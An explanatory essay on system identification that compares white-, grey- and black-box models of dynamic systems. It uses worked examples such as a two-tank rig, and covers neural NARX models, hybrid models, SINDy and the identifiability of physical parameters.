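# Black-box and grey-box models of dynamic systems, and whether prediction amounts to understanding

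## Models of a dynamic system: white, grey and black boxes

A dynamic system is one whose present behaviour depends on its past as well as on what is acting on it now. A ship keeps turning after the helmsman straightens the wheel, and a room cools slowly when the heating stops. Engineers describe such a system with four groups of quantities. The inputs are the measured influences on the system, the outputs are the measured quantities the engineers care about, and the disturbances are the unmeasured influences. The state is what the system carries over from its past. Someone who knew the present state and all later inputs and disturbances could calculate every later output without knowing the system's history. Engineers usually don't measure the whole state, and the unmeasured part is called the hidden state.

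*Nonlinear System Identification* (Schoukens and Ljung, 2019) describes a laboratory rig at the University of Uppsala that has an input, an output, a hidden state and a disturbance. A pump lifts water from a reservoir into an upper tank. The water runs through a small hole into a lower tank, and through another hole back to the reservoir. The input is the voltage on the pump, and the output is the water level in the lower tank. The level in the upper tank is a hidden state because it governs how fast the lower tank fills but no sensor measures it. When the pump runs too hard, the upper tank overflows, and the disturbance is the partly random share of the spill that lands in the lower tank.

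System identification means building a mathematical model of a dynamic system from records of its inputs and outputs. An engineer chooses the inputs, records the outputs, settles on a set of candidate models, picks the one whose output is closest to the record, and then checks it on other data. Often the model fails this check, and the engineer starts again with different candidates or a better experiment. In *Perspectives on System Identification*, the control engineer Lennart Ljung writes, "We should thus not strive for the truth, but for reasonable approximations." His reason is that a set of candidates wide enough to contain the truth is also wide enough to fit the random errors in a particular record, and with limited data the harm from fitting those errors can outweigh the benefit of including the truth. A small set that still contains good approximations is therefore better, and knowledge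 of the physics is one way to find one.

### Three colours

A white-box model comes wholly from known laws, with known constants. For the two tanks, physics gives an outflow proportional to the square root of the depth, so that as long as nothing overflows (and leaving disturbances aside)

rate of change of x₁ = −k₁√x₁ + k₄u

rate of change of x₂ = k₂√x₁ − k₃√x₂

where x₁ and x₂ are the upper and lower levels and u is the pump voltage. An engineer who measured the holes, the tanks and the pump separately, and calculated k₁ to k₄ from those measurements, would have a white-box model without ever recording the rig in operation.

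The engineer could instead keep the equations but find the four constants by matching the model's output to the recorded levels. This gives a grey-box model, in which physical knowledge supplies part of the structure and data supply the rest. To build a black-box model, the engineer drops the equations, takes a flexible function such as a neural network, and adjusts its coefficients until it estimates the next level well from recent voltages and levels. No part of the function has to correspond to a hole or a tank.

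It can take very little physics to change the result. Ljung (2007), in *Some Aspects on Nonlinear System Identification*, gives the example of water warmed by an immersion heater, with the voltage as input and the temperature as output. In a linear model the response is proportional to the input, so doubling the voltage doubles the rise in temperature. But what drives the warming is the heater's power, and power goes with the square of the voltage. Say that 100 volts holds the water 10 degrees above the room. Then 200 volts supplies four times the power and, if heat leaks away in proportion to the difference in temperature, holds the water 40 degrees above the room. The linear model fitted at 100 volts gives 20. More data will not help, because the fault lies in the form of the model. Ljung's repair is to square the recorded voltages first and feed the squares to the same linear model. (Over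 a narrow band of voltages a straight line would have done well enough, so the fault could stay out of sight until somebody turned the heater up.)

### Ljung's scale of greys

Ljung calls the example trivial but recommends it as a template, since many attempts at identification have failed for lack of such a step. It also shows that grey-box models vary widely, from a full set of equations to a single squared input. He describes this range in several papers as a palette from white to black.

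The lightest shade of grey, "off-white", is careful physical modelling in which some constants are unknown. The tank equations with fitted constants are an example. Off-white modelling takes as much work as white-box modelling, because somebody still has to write down all the physics.

Next is semi-physical, or "smoke-grey", modelling, which uses physical knowledge less rigorously. Ljung's rule is that it should need only school physics and ten minutes. The heater is one example, and Schoukens and Ljung give another from a pulp factory in Skutskär, Sweden, where engineers wanted to know how long pulp stays in a buffer vessel. They measured a chemical property of the pulp as it entered and left. A linear model that predicted the output from the input reproduced about 21 per cent of the variation in the output. But the time pulp spends in the vessel depends on the volume divided by the flow,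 and both kept changing. So they resampled the data on a time scale that advances faster when the flow is large relative to the amount of pulp in the vessel. A linear model on the new time scale reproduced about 60 per cent of the variation.

Block-oriented models combine linear dynamic blocks with fixed nonlinear curves, whose output depends only on the current input. Putting the curve before the linear block suits a machine with a nonlinear actuator, and putting it after suits one with a nonlinear sensor. For a hydraulic crane that lifts logs, the best linear model from hydraulic pressure to the position of the crane's tip reproduced 42 per cent of the variation, and putting a curve before a linear block raised that to 72 per cent. The fitted curve was essentially a saturation, meaning that beyond a certain pressure, more pressure added little. In this case, the physical interpretation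 came after the fit. Engineers can also combine many such blocks without interpreting them physically, which is why Schoukens and Ljung call these models "slate-grey", a fairly dark shade.

Local linear models rest on knowing which measured quantity marks the system's working point. For a single tank with level h and inflow u, take

rate of change of h = −√h + u

Close to a steady level h\*, a small excess drains away at a rate of 1/(2√h\*) times the excess. This factor is 0.5 at a level of 1 and 0.25 at a level of 4, so a linear model that is right at the lower level predicts draining twice as fast as it should at the higher one. The remedy is to fit a separate linear model for each range of levels and blend their outputs according to the current level. For an aircraft, speed and altitude would replace the level.

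At the black end stand flexible functions. A common recipe adds up many copies of one simple shape κ, each stretched, shifted and weighted:

g(x) = α₁κ(β₁(x − γ₁)) + α₂κ(β₂(x − γ₂)) + …

If each term in the sum is a soft step, the model is a neural network with one hidden layer. With enough terms, the sum can approximate any reasonable function as closely as one likes. Schoukens and Ljung warn that such models strongly resemble curve-fitting and may capture nothing intrinsic to the system. Even darker, "pit-black" methods have no formula for the whole system. They keep the raw record and average the outputs that followed the most similar past situations.

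The order of models in the middle of the scale is a matter of judgement. Ljung's 2007 paper groups semi-physical, block-oriented and local linear models as dark greys and discusses them in that order, whereas the 2019 article ranks local linear models as lighter than block-oriented ones. In *Approaches to Identification of Nonlinear Systems*, Ljung treats some models as darker because the engineer does not know beforehand what makes the system shift between regimes.

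*An Engineer-Friendly Terminology of White, Black and Grey-Box Models* (Boos, Mälzer and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways engineers use these terms. The older usage classifies a model by whether it came from knowledge or data. The newer one, which spread with machine learning, classifies it by whether a person can follow its workings. A finite-element simulation, which divides an object into many small pieces and solves the physics for all of them, comes from known laws but may be too complicated for anyone to follow. A decision tree comes from data, but people can read it. The paper classes these as two different kinds of grey-box model.

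*Recovering Governing Equations from Solution Data* (Pan and Bölcskei, 2026) classifies methods that search data for an explicit equation as white-box, whereas white models on Ljung's scale come from first principles. The meaning of "grey box" also varies. *Scalable Identification of Physics-Based and Neural Dynamics from Partial Measurements* (2026) uses it for models that combine physical structure with a neural network for the unknown dynamics, also called hybrid models. *Attenuated in-context identification in time-series foundation models* (2026) uses it for the true equations with unknown constants.

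The older usage is better for asking about understanding. If "grey" meant "intelligible", the question of whether grey-box models are easier to understand would be settled by definition.

### One-step prediction and simulation

Whatever its colour, a model can face an easy test or a hard one. In the simplest case the model is a function g of the last output and the last input, with fitted coefficients θ. Ljung writes the one-step prediction as

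ŷₚ(t) = g(y(t−1), u(t−1); θ)

and the simulation as

ŷₛ(t) = g(ŷₛ(t−1), u(t−1); θ)

One-step prediction and simulation use the same function. Prediction uses the real measurement y(t−1) at each step, while simulation is given only the inputs and uses the model's own previous output in place of the measurement. Computing the response to a hypothetical input over more than a step or two requires simulation, because there are no measurements from an experiment that has not been run.

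Errors can therefore accumulate in simulation but not in one-step prediction. Schoukens and Ljung take a system in which each output equals the previous output plus the input plus a constant C, and a model that leaves out C. The one-step prediction is always wrong by C, while the simulation is wrong by Ct after t steps. If C is 0.1, the one-step error looks negligible, but the simulation error reaches 10 after a hundred steps.

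A simulation can also diverge from the real system even when the model's one-step predictions are close. Suppose a quantity shrinks by one per cent a step and the model has it growing by one per cent. Each one-step prediction is off by only about two per cent, but if both start at 1, after a hundred steps the real quantity has fallen to 0.37 and the simulated one has risen to 2.7.

Frequent sampling makes one-step prediction even easier. The water level in a tank hardly moves in a few seconds, so a forecast that repeats the last reading will score well without any knowledge of tanks. On the Uppsala rig, with a reading every four seconds, a black-box model that used the last 15 inputs and outputs had a one-step error of 0.057 per cent and a simulation error of 4.62 per cent, about eighty times larger. The plain grey-box model, a physical model with fitted constants, had a simulation error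 of 5.93 per cent on test data, and a version with extra terms for flow losses had 1.78 per cent. The black-box model's simulation error fell between those of the two grey-box models, and knowing only the type of each model would not have been enough to predict that order.

A model can be good and still have a large simulation error. If strong disturbances act on the system, a simulation will miss their effect even if the model is perfect, whereas one-step prediction uses the latest measurement, which already reflects that effect. One-step prediction is also the relevant test for many controllers, because they constantly act on new measurements. Schoukens and Ljung advise against putting great effort into a simulation model when a simple predictor is enough.

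### Validation on fresh data

Both tests mean little when run on the data used to build the model, because a model with enough parameters can fit almost any data. Ljung recalls the saying that four parameters are enough to draw an elephant and a fifth will make it wag its tail. Engineers therefore set aside a second record, the validation data, and measure the model's error on it.

Statistical theory gives an idea of how much worse to expect it to be. For a model with d fitted parameters and N data points, one standard approximation multiplies the mean squared error on the original data by

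(1 + d/N) / (1 − d/N)

With 100 data points, the factor is 1.5 for a model with 20 parameters and 3 for a model with 50. A good fit to the original data is weaker evidence of accurate prediction when the model is more flexible, as black-box models tend to be.

The formula assumes that the fresh data arise under the same conditions as the old. Schoukens and Ljung show why this matters using an electronic circuit that imitates a weight on a spring which stiffens as it stretches. They fitted a black-box model to part of one experiment and checked it on another part of the same kind, where the errors were small. Then they checked it on a second experiment, whose input had nearly the same peak size and the same mix of frequencies but swept through the frequencies in order. The sweep drove the circuit into states that it had never reached in the first experiment, and the errors there were much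 larger. An engineer who compared only the inputs would have had no warning that the model was extrapolating. Schoukens and Ljung advise validating a model on data that cover its whole intended use, which requires knowing what that use will be.

### Predicting, controlling and comprehending

Validation shows whether a model is good enough for a particular purpose, such as predicting a system, controlling it or understanding it. Each of these can be achieved without the other two. Philosophers define understanding in competing ways, but for practical ends it can mean a person's ability to say why a system behaves as it does, what an intervention would change and where a fault lies.

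A holidaymaker with a tide table can predict high water to within minutes, but cannot control the sea and may not know how the moon affects the tides.

A person can get a shower to a comfortable temperature by adjusting the tap and waiting, without knowing the plumbing or being able to predict the temperature at a given setting. Similarly, a model can be good enough for designing a controller even if it simulates the system badly. *Identification for Control* (Gevers, 2005) reviews fifteen years of work on identifying models for this purpose. Suppose a system's output y changes at the rate −y + u, where u is the input, and a model leaves out the −y. Under a constant input of 1, the real output settles at 1, while the model's output rises for ever. But the model is good enough for designing a controller that sets the input to 100 times the gap between a target and the output. With that controller,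 the real output settles at 99 per cent of the target and the model's at 100 per cent, and they get there at almost the same speed.

Someone can also understand a system without being able to predict or control its output. An engineer who maintains a lottery machine can explain how the air jet tosses the balls, what a weaker jet would do, and which worn part is making the machine jam, but cannot predict which numbers will be drawn or make a chosen number come up.

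## How black-box and grey-box models are fitted to data

A grey-box model may have only a few unknown parameters to fit, each with a physical meaning, while a neural network has hundreds or millions that have no individual meaning. The two kinds of model therefore need different data and fail in different ways.

### A neural black-box model

A very common black-box form is the NARX model (short for "nonlinear autoregressive with exogenous inputs"). It computes the next output from a fixed number of past outputs and past inputs:

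ŷ(t) = g(y(t−1), …, y(t−p), u(t−1), …, u(t−q); θ)

Statisticians call the past values inside the bracket regressors. Once the engineer has chosen them, the computer can fit the model without reference to time. Each moment in the record gives one point, with the regressors as its coordinates and the output as its height, and the computer fits a surface to these points.

The past values make up for the hidden state. On the two-tank rig the hidden state is the upper level x₁, and rearranging the equation for the lower tank gives

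√x₁ = (rate of change of x₂ + k₃√x₂) / k₂

and two successive readings of the lower level give a rough value for its rate of change. A network that receives both readings can therefore allow for the upper level without anybody having written the equation down. Sensor noise makes a rate worked out from two readings unreliable, which is one reason to include more of them. Reading the sensor more often is no cure. Aguirre (2019), in *A Bird's Eye View of Nonlinear System Identification*, warns that very frequent readings are nearly copies of one another, and that the calculation then becomes ill-conditioned, meaning that tiny errors in the data cause large errors in the coefficients.

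Next the engineer chooses the function g. Suppose it is a network with one hidden layer of ten soft steps, and the regressors are 15 past inputs and 15 past outputs. Each step needs 30 weights, an offset and a height, which makes 320 numbers in all. The computer looks for the values that minimise the mean squared error over the N points of the record:

V(θ) = (1/N) × sum over t of [y(t) − ŷ(t)]²

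No formula gives the weights that minimize V, because the weights sit inside the curved steps. Instead, the computer starts from random values and changes them a little at a time in whatever direction reduces V. It may stop in a local minimum, where every small change makes the fit worse although a better fit exists elsewhere. Ljung suggests trying several random starts and keeping the best result.

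The engineer can avoid the search by fixing the shapes in advance and fitting only their heights. The problem is then ordinary least squares, which a computer solves in one step. Polynomial models can be fitted this way, and Schoukens and Ljung give this as one reason why NARX models are so popular. But the number of possible terms grows quickly. With 30 regressors and products of up to three of them, there are 5,456. Aguirre warns that a model with too many terms can have badly wrong dynamics, so the engineer or a selection procedure has to remove most of them.

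### Bias and variance

To describe the trade-off between a model that is too rigid and one that fits the noise, statisticians imagine that the engineer repeats the experiment many times, with the same inputs and fresh noise, and fits a new model each time. Bias is the gap between the average of these models and the truth. Variance measures how widely the individual models scatter around their average. At any one point,

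expected squared error = bias² + variance

A simple smoother illustrates the trade-off between bias and variance. Suppose the true curve is y = x², there are 50 evenly spaced readings per unit of x, and the noise in each reading has a variance of 1. An engineer estimates the curve at x = 0 by averaging all readings within a distance w. With w = 0.1, the average covers ten readings, so its variance is 0.1 and its bias is negligible. With w = 1, it covers a hundred readings, which cuts the variance to 0.01, but the curve rises to 1 at the edges of the window, so the bias is one third. The expected squared error is 0.10 with w = 0.1 and 0.12 with w = 1, but only 0.03 with w = 0.5.

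Using fewer steps in a network is like widening the window. The engineer can also keep a large network and add a penalty to V, usually a constant δ times the sum of the squared coefficients. The penalty pulls coefficients towards zero unless the data determine them well. Ljung shows that raising δ lowers the effective number of parameters, so a network with 320 coefficients may behave, statistically, like one with 40. *Deep networks for system identification* (2023) describes both the classical approach, which tunes the number of parameters, and the alternative, which searches directly in a space of very many dimensions and needs a penalty because the data alone do not determine the answer. In practice the engineer tries several settings and keeps the one with the smallest error on validation data.

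The last step is to simulate. *NARX Identification using Derivative-Based Regularized Neural Networks* (2022) points out that a neural NARX model tends to simulate poorly, because it was fitted to minimise one-step error and was flexible enough to overfit. One remedy is to feed the model's own outputs back during fitting as well, so that V measures simulation error. This takes considerably more computation, because changing any coefficient now affects every later output in the run.

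No choice of δ can make up for information missing from the data. Svedlund, Cronrath and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Data-Efficient and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, advise that the input should cover the whole range in which the model will be used. Aguirre adds that features of a system that do not show up in the data will most likely be missing from a black-box model too. His example is a driver who slows down before a speed bump to keep the suspension from bouncing. Data from a year of such driving would contain very little information about the suspension. An engineer modelling a nonlinear system would want large, varied inputs, but these may be unsafe in a factory.

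### Neural state-space models

Some systems don't fit the NARX form at all. Schoukens and Ljung give the case of an output that is the square of a hidden linear response. Squaring destroys the sign, so a hidden value of 3 and one of −3 produce the same reading although the system will go on differently from each. A neural state-space model carries a state of its own from step to step:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t); θ)

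ŷ(t) = h(x(t); θ)

with networks for both f and h. The model still needs a state to start from. *Neural Scaling Laws for Learning-based Identification of Nonlinear Systems* (2025) describes SUBNET, a design in which a third network, the encoder, estimates the starting state from a stretch of recent inputs and outputs. The computer fits all three networks together.

The engineer chooses the number of states in a neural state-space model, but what they represent depends on the fit. If one set of networks reproduces the record, another set whose states are double the original ones, or mixtures of them, can reproduce it equally well. A model of the two tanks might therefore have two states, neither of which is a water level.

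### A grey-box model

Here the work starts on paper. The engineer writes the state equations with the unknown constants left as letters:

dx/dt = f(x, u, θ)

y = h(x, u, θ) + measurement noise

For a single tank with level h, inflow u and one unknown outflow constant k, the state equation could be dh/dt = −k√h + u. The computer starts with guesses for k and the initial level, then simulates the tank in small time steps. If the level is 4 and the inflow is 1, then with k = 1 the level falls at a rate of 1, so after 0.1 time units the model gives 3.90. With k = 1.2 the rate is 1.4 and the model gives 3.86. The computer simulates the whole record, adds up the squared differences between simulated and measured levels, changes k and tries again. The initial levels can matter as much as the constants. On the Uppsala rig the water was already moving when the recording began, so the modellers had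 to estimate the initial levels too.

Minimising the simulation error is the right method if all the noise is in the sensor. When the errors in the readings are independent and follow the bell curve, it gives the maximum-likelihood estimate, the set of constants under which the record would have been most probable. Disturbances inside the system break this rule. Schoukens and Ljung take an output that is the square of an input u plus a disturbance w:

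(u + w)² = u² + 2uw + w²

The error is now 2uw + w², which grows with the input and doesn't average out to zero. If w has a variance of 1, an input of 2 produces an average output of 5 instead of 4. A model fitted as though all the noise were in the sensor will absorb the extra 1 into its constants.

The remedy is to estimate the hidden state while fitting the model. *Scalable Identification of Physics-Based and Neural Dynamics from Partial Measurements* divides the record into short windows. For each window, an inner calculation finds the sequence of states that best fits both the equations and the measurements, allowing for disturbances and sensor noise, and predicts the next output. An outer calculation then adjusts the model's constants to improve those predictions. Each outer step repeats all the inner calculations, so fitting 16 constants for a racing car took hours.

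Local minima are a problem for grey-box models too, even with a single unknown. Suppose a pendulum swings ten times during a record, and the computer has to find its rate of swing by matching it with a simulated pendulum that starts in step with it and swings equally far. There is a local minimum where the simulated pendulum swings about 11.25 times. Slowing it toward the true rate makes the fit worse until it swings about 10.7 times, because its peaks first move further out of step with the real ones. A search that only moves in whichever direction improves the fit will therefore stay at the local minimum.

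Physical knowledge helps by suggesting a sensible first guess. Sometimes algebra does better. Ljung gives the example

dx₁/dt = θx₂², dx₂/dt = u, y = x₁

where only u and y are measured. Differentiating y once gives y′ = θx₂². Differentiating again gives y″ = 2θx₂u, and squaring that gives

(y″)² = 4θ²x₂²u² = 4θ y′ u²

The hidden x₂ no longer appears, and θ only multiplies measurable quantities, so least squares can find θ without a search. But differentiating a noisy record twice greatly amplifies the noise, so Ljung suggests using this estimate as a starting point for the ordinary fit. For larger models, the algebra soon becomes too complex to carry out.

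### Why data are always sparse

Data can't take the place of equations, because the number of combinations of regressor values to cover grows too quickly. Ljung shows this by dividing the range of each regressor into ten intervals, which gives 100 boxes for two regressors, 100,000 for five, ten billion for ten and 10³⁰ for 30. At one reading every four seconds, as on the Uppsala rig, putting a single reading in each of ten billion boxes would take almost 1,300 years, even if no box ever got two.

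The count is too high, since most of the boxes never occur. For example, the water level cannot jump from full to empty and back within three readings. Ljung also remarks that neural networks, in which each soft step bends the surface in only one direction, would hardly succeed as often as they do unless real nonlinearities tended to run along just a few directions. But many surfaces will still fit the points of any real record equally well and differ between those points, and the method determines which surface results. Machine-learning researchers use the term inductive bias for the kinds of function a method tends to produce when the data leave the choice open. Sivaranjani, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Control-Oriented System Identification*, argue that known physics makes a good inductive bias because a model that obeys it will probably generalise better, even if it fits the original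 data slightly less well, and should need fewer data.

Ljung's tank shows what the physics is worth. The true system is

dh/dt = −√h + u

The level is steady when the outflow √h equals the inflow u, so the steady level is u². Suppose the engineer has recorded the tank only at levels close to 1. A linear model fitted to that record will be close to

dh/dt = −½(h − 1) + (u − 1)

and its steady level is 1 + 2(u − 1). The grey-box model is dh/dt = −k√h + u with k unknown. A single steady reading, a level of 1 at an inflow of 1, is enough to give k = 1, and the model's steady level is then (u/k)², or u².

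| Steady inflow | True level | Linear model | Grey-box model | True level if the tank overflows at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.16 | −0.2 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Near a level of 1 the two models predict equally well, and tests on data from that range would barely distinguish them. At an inflow of 0.4 the linear model predicts a water level below the bottom of the tank. The grey-box model stays accurate at both lower and higher inflows because it includes the square root. Noise does less harm than one might expect. If it raised the estimate of k to 1.05, the grey-box model would predict a level of about 3.6 at an inflow of 2, where the true level is 4.

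A neural network fitted to the same narrow record would have nothing to guide it at an inflow of 2. Outside the data its surface goes wherever the fitted steps happen to take it. Schoukens and Ljung tell engineers to avoid extrapolation "at all cost" unless physical insight describes the surface there. (Given a record that ran from empty to full, the network could do as well as the grey-box model, and it would not have needed anybody to know about the square root.)

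If the tank overflows at a level of 3, the grey-box model is wrong at an inflow of 2, where it still predicts 4. The linear model correctly predicts 3, but only by luck, since at an inflow of 2.5 it would predict 4 while the actual level stayed at 3. A grey-box model extrapolates correctly only where its assumed physical structure holds, and the engineer could not have learned about the overflow from data recorded near a level of 1.

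### Hybrid models

If the record does contain overflows, the engineer can write an overflow term, as the modellers of the Uppsala rig did. When nobody knows the form of the missing physics, a hybrid model leaves it to a neural network:

dx/dt = physics(x, u, θ) + network(x, u)

Singh, Lavda and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Grey-Box Dynamics Matching*, use an electrical circuit as an illustration. A source with voltage V drives a current I through a coil L, a capacitor C and a resistor R. If U is the voltage on the capacitor, then

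dU/dt = I/C

dI/dt = (V − U)/L − (R/L)I

The physical part of the model includes the coil and the capacitor but not the resistor, so the network has to learn the term −(R/L)I from the data.

Singh and colleagues fit a hybrid model by matching its slopes to those in the data, without simulating it. If the current was 1.0 amperes at one reading and 1.2 amperes a tenth of a second later, it rose at about 2 amperes per second, and the computer adjusts the physics and network parts of the model together until their outputs add up to 2 at that point. The more obvious method is to simulate the model and work backwards through the simulation to find how each coefficient affected the error, but this is slow and can become unstable over long runs. Slope matching needs records of the whole state, so it cannot be used in its simplest form on the two-tank rig.

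Their experiments support the claim that including known physics reduces the amount of data a model needs. On three simulated systems, with between 10 and 1,000 training examples, two different grey-box methods each had lower forecast errors than their black-box counterparts. With the largest training sets, however, the older grey-box method did worse than the best black-box method on three of four systems. The simulated data also came from equations that contained the known physics exactly, so the physical part of the models was incomplete but never wrong, which is not always the case with real machines.

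*Scalable Identification of Physics-Based and Neural Dynamics from Partial Measurements* includes a test on recordings from a real racing car. The physical part of the model combined the equations of motion with a standard tyre formula and had 16 unknown constants. A neural network with 1,380 coefficients corrected the tyre forces, so the predicted motion still followed Newton's laws. Adding the network reduced the mean squared one-step error on validation data by about 31 per cent but lengthened the fitting from under three hours to almost 24. A rival method, which kept the tyre formula but let a network vary its constants over time, did slightly better and took only four minutes to fit. The choice of which part of the model to make flexible can evidently matter as much as the amount of flexibility.

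When a model adds a network's output to a physical equation, a good fit does not settle the values of the physical parameters. In the tank, k = 1 with a network that outputs zero makes the same predictions as k = 0.5 with a network that outputs −0.5√h. Modellers can penalise the network's output, so that it takes over only what the physics cannot explain, or they can freeze the physical part altogether. *Model Augmentation for thermo-mechanical hysteretic dynamics* (2026) freezes it for a system in which pillars can stick or slip as temperatures change. The fixed linear model is right as long as every pillar sticks. After a slip, the deformation depends on the history of loading, which the linear model's states do not record, so a network that received only those states could not account for it. The hybrid model therefore has extra states to store the history as well as networks to correct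 the equations.

### Penalties and built-in laws

Physical knowledge can also shape a network without a separate physical term. A physics-informed neural network usually takes time as its input and gives the state at that time as its output, so that it represents one solution of the equations. For the tank it would be a curve ĥ(t), and the computer would minimise

average of [measured level − ĥ(t)]² + λ × average of [dĥ/dt + k√ĥ − u]²

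The second bracket is zero wherever the curve obeys the tank equation. Suppose ĥ is 4, the inflow is 1 and k is 1 at some moment. By the equation, the level should fall at a rate of 1. If the curve falls at 0.8, the bracket equals 0.2 and its square, 0.04, goes into the average. The computer can evaluate the penalty at times without readings, so the equation constrains the curve even where data are sparse. It can also adjust k during the same fit.

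The engineer must choose λ. A small value lets the curve deviate from the law where there are few readings, while a large one makes it follow the law even where the law is false, as in an overflowing tank. In the basic form, the curve ĥ(t) applies to only one starting level and one history of inflow, so the engineer has to fit the network again for a different inflow.

Sivaranjani and colleagues class such penalties as soft constraints. A hard constraint excludes every model that breaks the rule, for instance any with a negative outflow constant. The engineer can also choose a form of model that cannot break it. A Hamiltonian neural network does this for the conservation of energy. Take a frictionless pendulum with angle q and momentum p. The network learns a single function, the energy H(q, p), and the motion follows from its slopes:

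dq/dt = ∂H/∂p

dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

The rate at which H changes is then

(∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q) = 0

whatever the network's coefficients are. Even a badly fitted model of this kind conserves its own H exactly. The same guarantee makes it the wrong model for a pendulum with friction, which loses energy and comes to rest.

### Searching for the equation

Sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics, or SINDy, uses data to select the terms of an equation from a list of candidates supplied by the engineer. *An Introduction to Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics for Engineering Applications* (Li, Larrañaga and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure. The computer first calculates the rate of change of each state from the recorded data and evaluates every candidate term at every reading. It then fits a coefficient for each term by ordinary least squares. Next, it sets all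 coefficients below a threshold to zero and refits the remaining terms, repeating these two steps until the list stops changing. The procedure is based on the assumption that most physical systems obey equations with few terms.

For the tank, let the candidates be a constant, h, √h and u, and suppose the first fit gives

dh/dt = 0.03 + 0.02h − 1.05√h + 1.00u

A threshold of 0.1 removes the constant and the h term, and a second fit to the other two terms would give something close to −√h + u. A threshold of 2 would have removed every term, and one of 0.01 would have kept the two false ones. The choice of units also affects which terms are removed. In millimetres a level might be 100, and a coefficient of 0.001 on h² would look small enough to delete even though the term would contribute 10 to the rate of change. Li and colleagues recommend rescaling the candidate terms before fitting when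 their sizes differ widely.

Engineers seldom measure the rates of change directly, and estimating them from noisy readings can introduce large errors. If a reading contains a ripple of size A and frequency ω, its derivative contains one of size Aω. A ripple of 0.01 at 100 radians per second becomes an error of 1 per second, as large as the true rate at which the tank drains from a level of 1 with no inflow. Smoothing the record first helps, as do versions of SINDy that integrate both sides of the equation over stretches of time instead of differentiating point by point. Another extension repeats the fit on many random samples of the data to show which terms recur.

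Whether a short equation exists can depend on the choice of variables. A camera filming a pendulum records the horizontal and vertical position of the weight, and the law of motion is complicated in those coordinates. The equation for the angle has a single term, proportional to the sine of the angle. SINDy will not easily find this equation from the positions, so the engineer should convert them to angles first.

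Li and colleagues also show how to combine the search with known physics. The full equations of a quadcopter, a small aircraft with four rotors, contain so many products and rotations that the standard method does not easily recover them. Most of those terms follow from rigid-body mechanics, so the engineer can fix them and their coefficients and search only for the forces and turning moments. The result resembles a hybrid model, but with a short formula in place of the network.

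Li and colleagues write that SINDy models tend to extrapolate better than networks with too many parameters. That depends on the list. As *AutoSINDy* (2026) notes, most extensions of the method improve the selection of terms and the handling of noise but leave the user to choose the candidates, and *Machine Learning of Nonlinear Waves* (2025) says that choosing them well often takes expertise in the field. Users commonly begin with polynomials, and the square root is not a polynomial. If the candidates for the tank are only a constant, h and u, and the record stays near a level of 1, the search will return something close to

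dh/dt = −½ − ½h + u

This short, readable equation fits the record well. It is the linear model from the table, rearranged, and it predicts a water level of −0.2 at an inflow of 0.4.

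## When estimated parameters can be trusted as physical quantities

A short, readable equation can fit its data and still have coefficients that correspond to nothing in the machine, like the two halves in that linear tank equation. Engineers usually claim that the parameters of a grey-box model do have physical meaning. In dh/dt = −k√h + u, k is supposed to reflect the size of the hole. A good fit alone does not establish this, but an engineer could check it by measuring the hole, and would expect k to rise as the edges wore away.

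### What the data could settle in principle

A parameter is identifiable if the data could, in principle, fix it to a single value. Ljung calls a whole model globally identifiable if no two different sets of parameter values can produce the same measured signals. He and Torkel Glad proved in 1994 that, for noise-free polynomial equations, this holds exactly when the equations can be turned into a linear regression, in which the parameters only multiply quantities computed from the measurements. Ljung's example from the previous section,

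dx₁/dt = θx₂², dx₂/dt = u, y = x₁

passes this test. Differentiating y twice and squaring gave (y″)² = 4θy′u², where θ is the only unknown.

The experiment still has to produce data that determine θ. If u is zero throughout, x₂ never changes and y rises at the constant rate θx₂². A rate of 4 could come from θ = 1 with x₂ = 2 or from θ = 4 with x₂ = 1, and the regression equation reduces to 0 = 0, so it can't distinguish them. If the engineer sets u to 1, the two cases can be distinguished because y″ starts at 4 if θ is 1 and at 8 if θ is 4.

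The starting state can hide a parameter in the same way. Pan and Bölcskei give an example that amounts to

dx₁/dt = x₁, dx₂/dt = cx₁ + x₂

If x₁ starts at zero it stays there, and c = 1 and c = 5 give identical solutions.

Some models fail whatever the experiment. Suppose a pump delivers a flow of a per volt and a share b of that flow reaches the tank:

dh/dt = −√h + abu

The parameters a and b affect the level only through their product ab. The values a = 2 and b = 0.5 give the same record as a = 1.25 and b = 0.8, so no amount of data on voltage and level can distinguish the two pairs.

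The equations for the two-tank rig have the same defect in a less obvious form. If the engineer halves k₁, doubles k₂, divides k₄ by four and starts the upper tank at a quarter of its former level, the lower level is unchanged for every pump voltage, as long as nothing overflows. A record of the lower level can therefore determine k₃ and the products k₁k₂ and k₂²k₄, but not k₁, k₂ and k₄ separately. Separating them requires information from outside the record, such as the fact that the two tanks have the same cross-section. In that case, water that lowers the upper level by a centimetre raises the lower one by a centimetre, so k₁ equals k₂ and all three constants can be determined.

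With noisy data, it also matters how similar the solutions of two different equations can be. Pan and Bölcskei measure this by the worst-case gap between the two sets of solutions. For linear equations, the gap is at least proportional to the difference between the equations. For a broad class of nonlinear equations, they can guarantee only that the gap is at least proportional to the square of that difference. Two equations that differ by 0.01 might then have solutions that differ by about 0.0001, which few sensors would register.

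### Sloppy models

A parameter can be identifiable in principle and still out of reach in practice. Let the tank have two unknown constants:

dh/dt = −k√h + bu

At a steady level k√h equals bu, so for a given input the level depends only on the ratio b/k. For a given ratio, k affects only how fast the level responds. Suppose the input rises slowly past 1, by 0.001 per unit of time. With k = b = 1 the level lags about 0.004 behind its steady value, and with k = b = 2 it lags about 0.002 behind. Sensor noise of 0.01 could easily hide that difference, whereas raising b alone by 10 per cent would raise the steady level by 21 per cent. A record of such slow changes therefore determines the ratio well but the two constants hardly at all. A model with k = b = 2 would still predict slow changes accurately, but after a sudden change it would predict that the level settles twice as fast as it does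 in the real tank.

Modellers call a model "sloppy" when the data determine a few combinations of its parameters tightly and leave the rest almost free. The tightly determined combinations are those along which the fitting error V curves steeply around its minimum, so that even a small change spoils the fit. Ljung shows that a penalty of strength δ leaves roughly as many effective parameters as there are directions with curvature above δ. In the flatter directions, the estimate ends up close to the value towards which the penalty pulls it. In a physical model, that value may be the engineer's first guess instead of zero, in which case the estimated constant is largely that guess.

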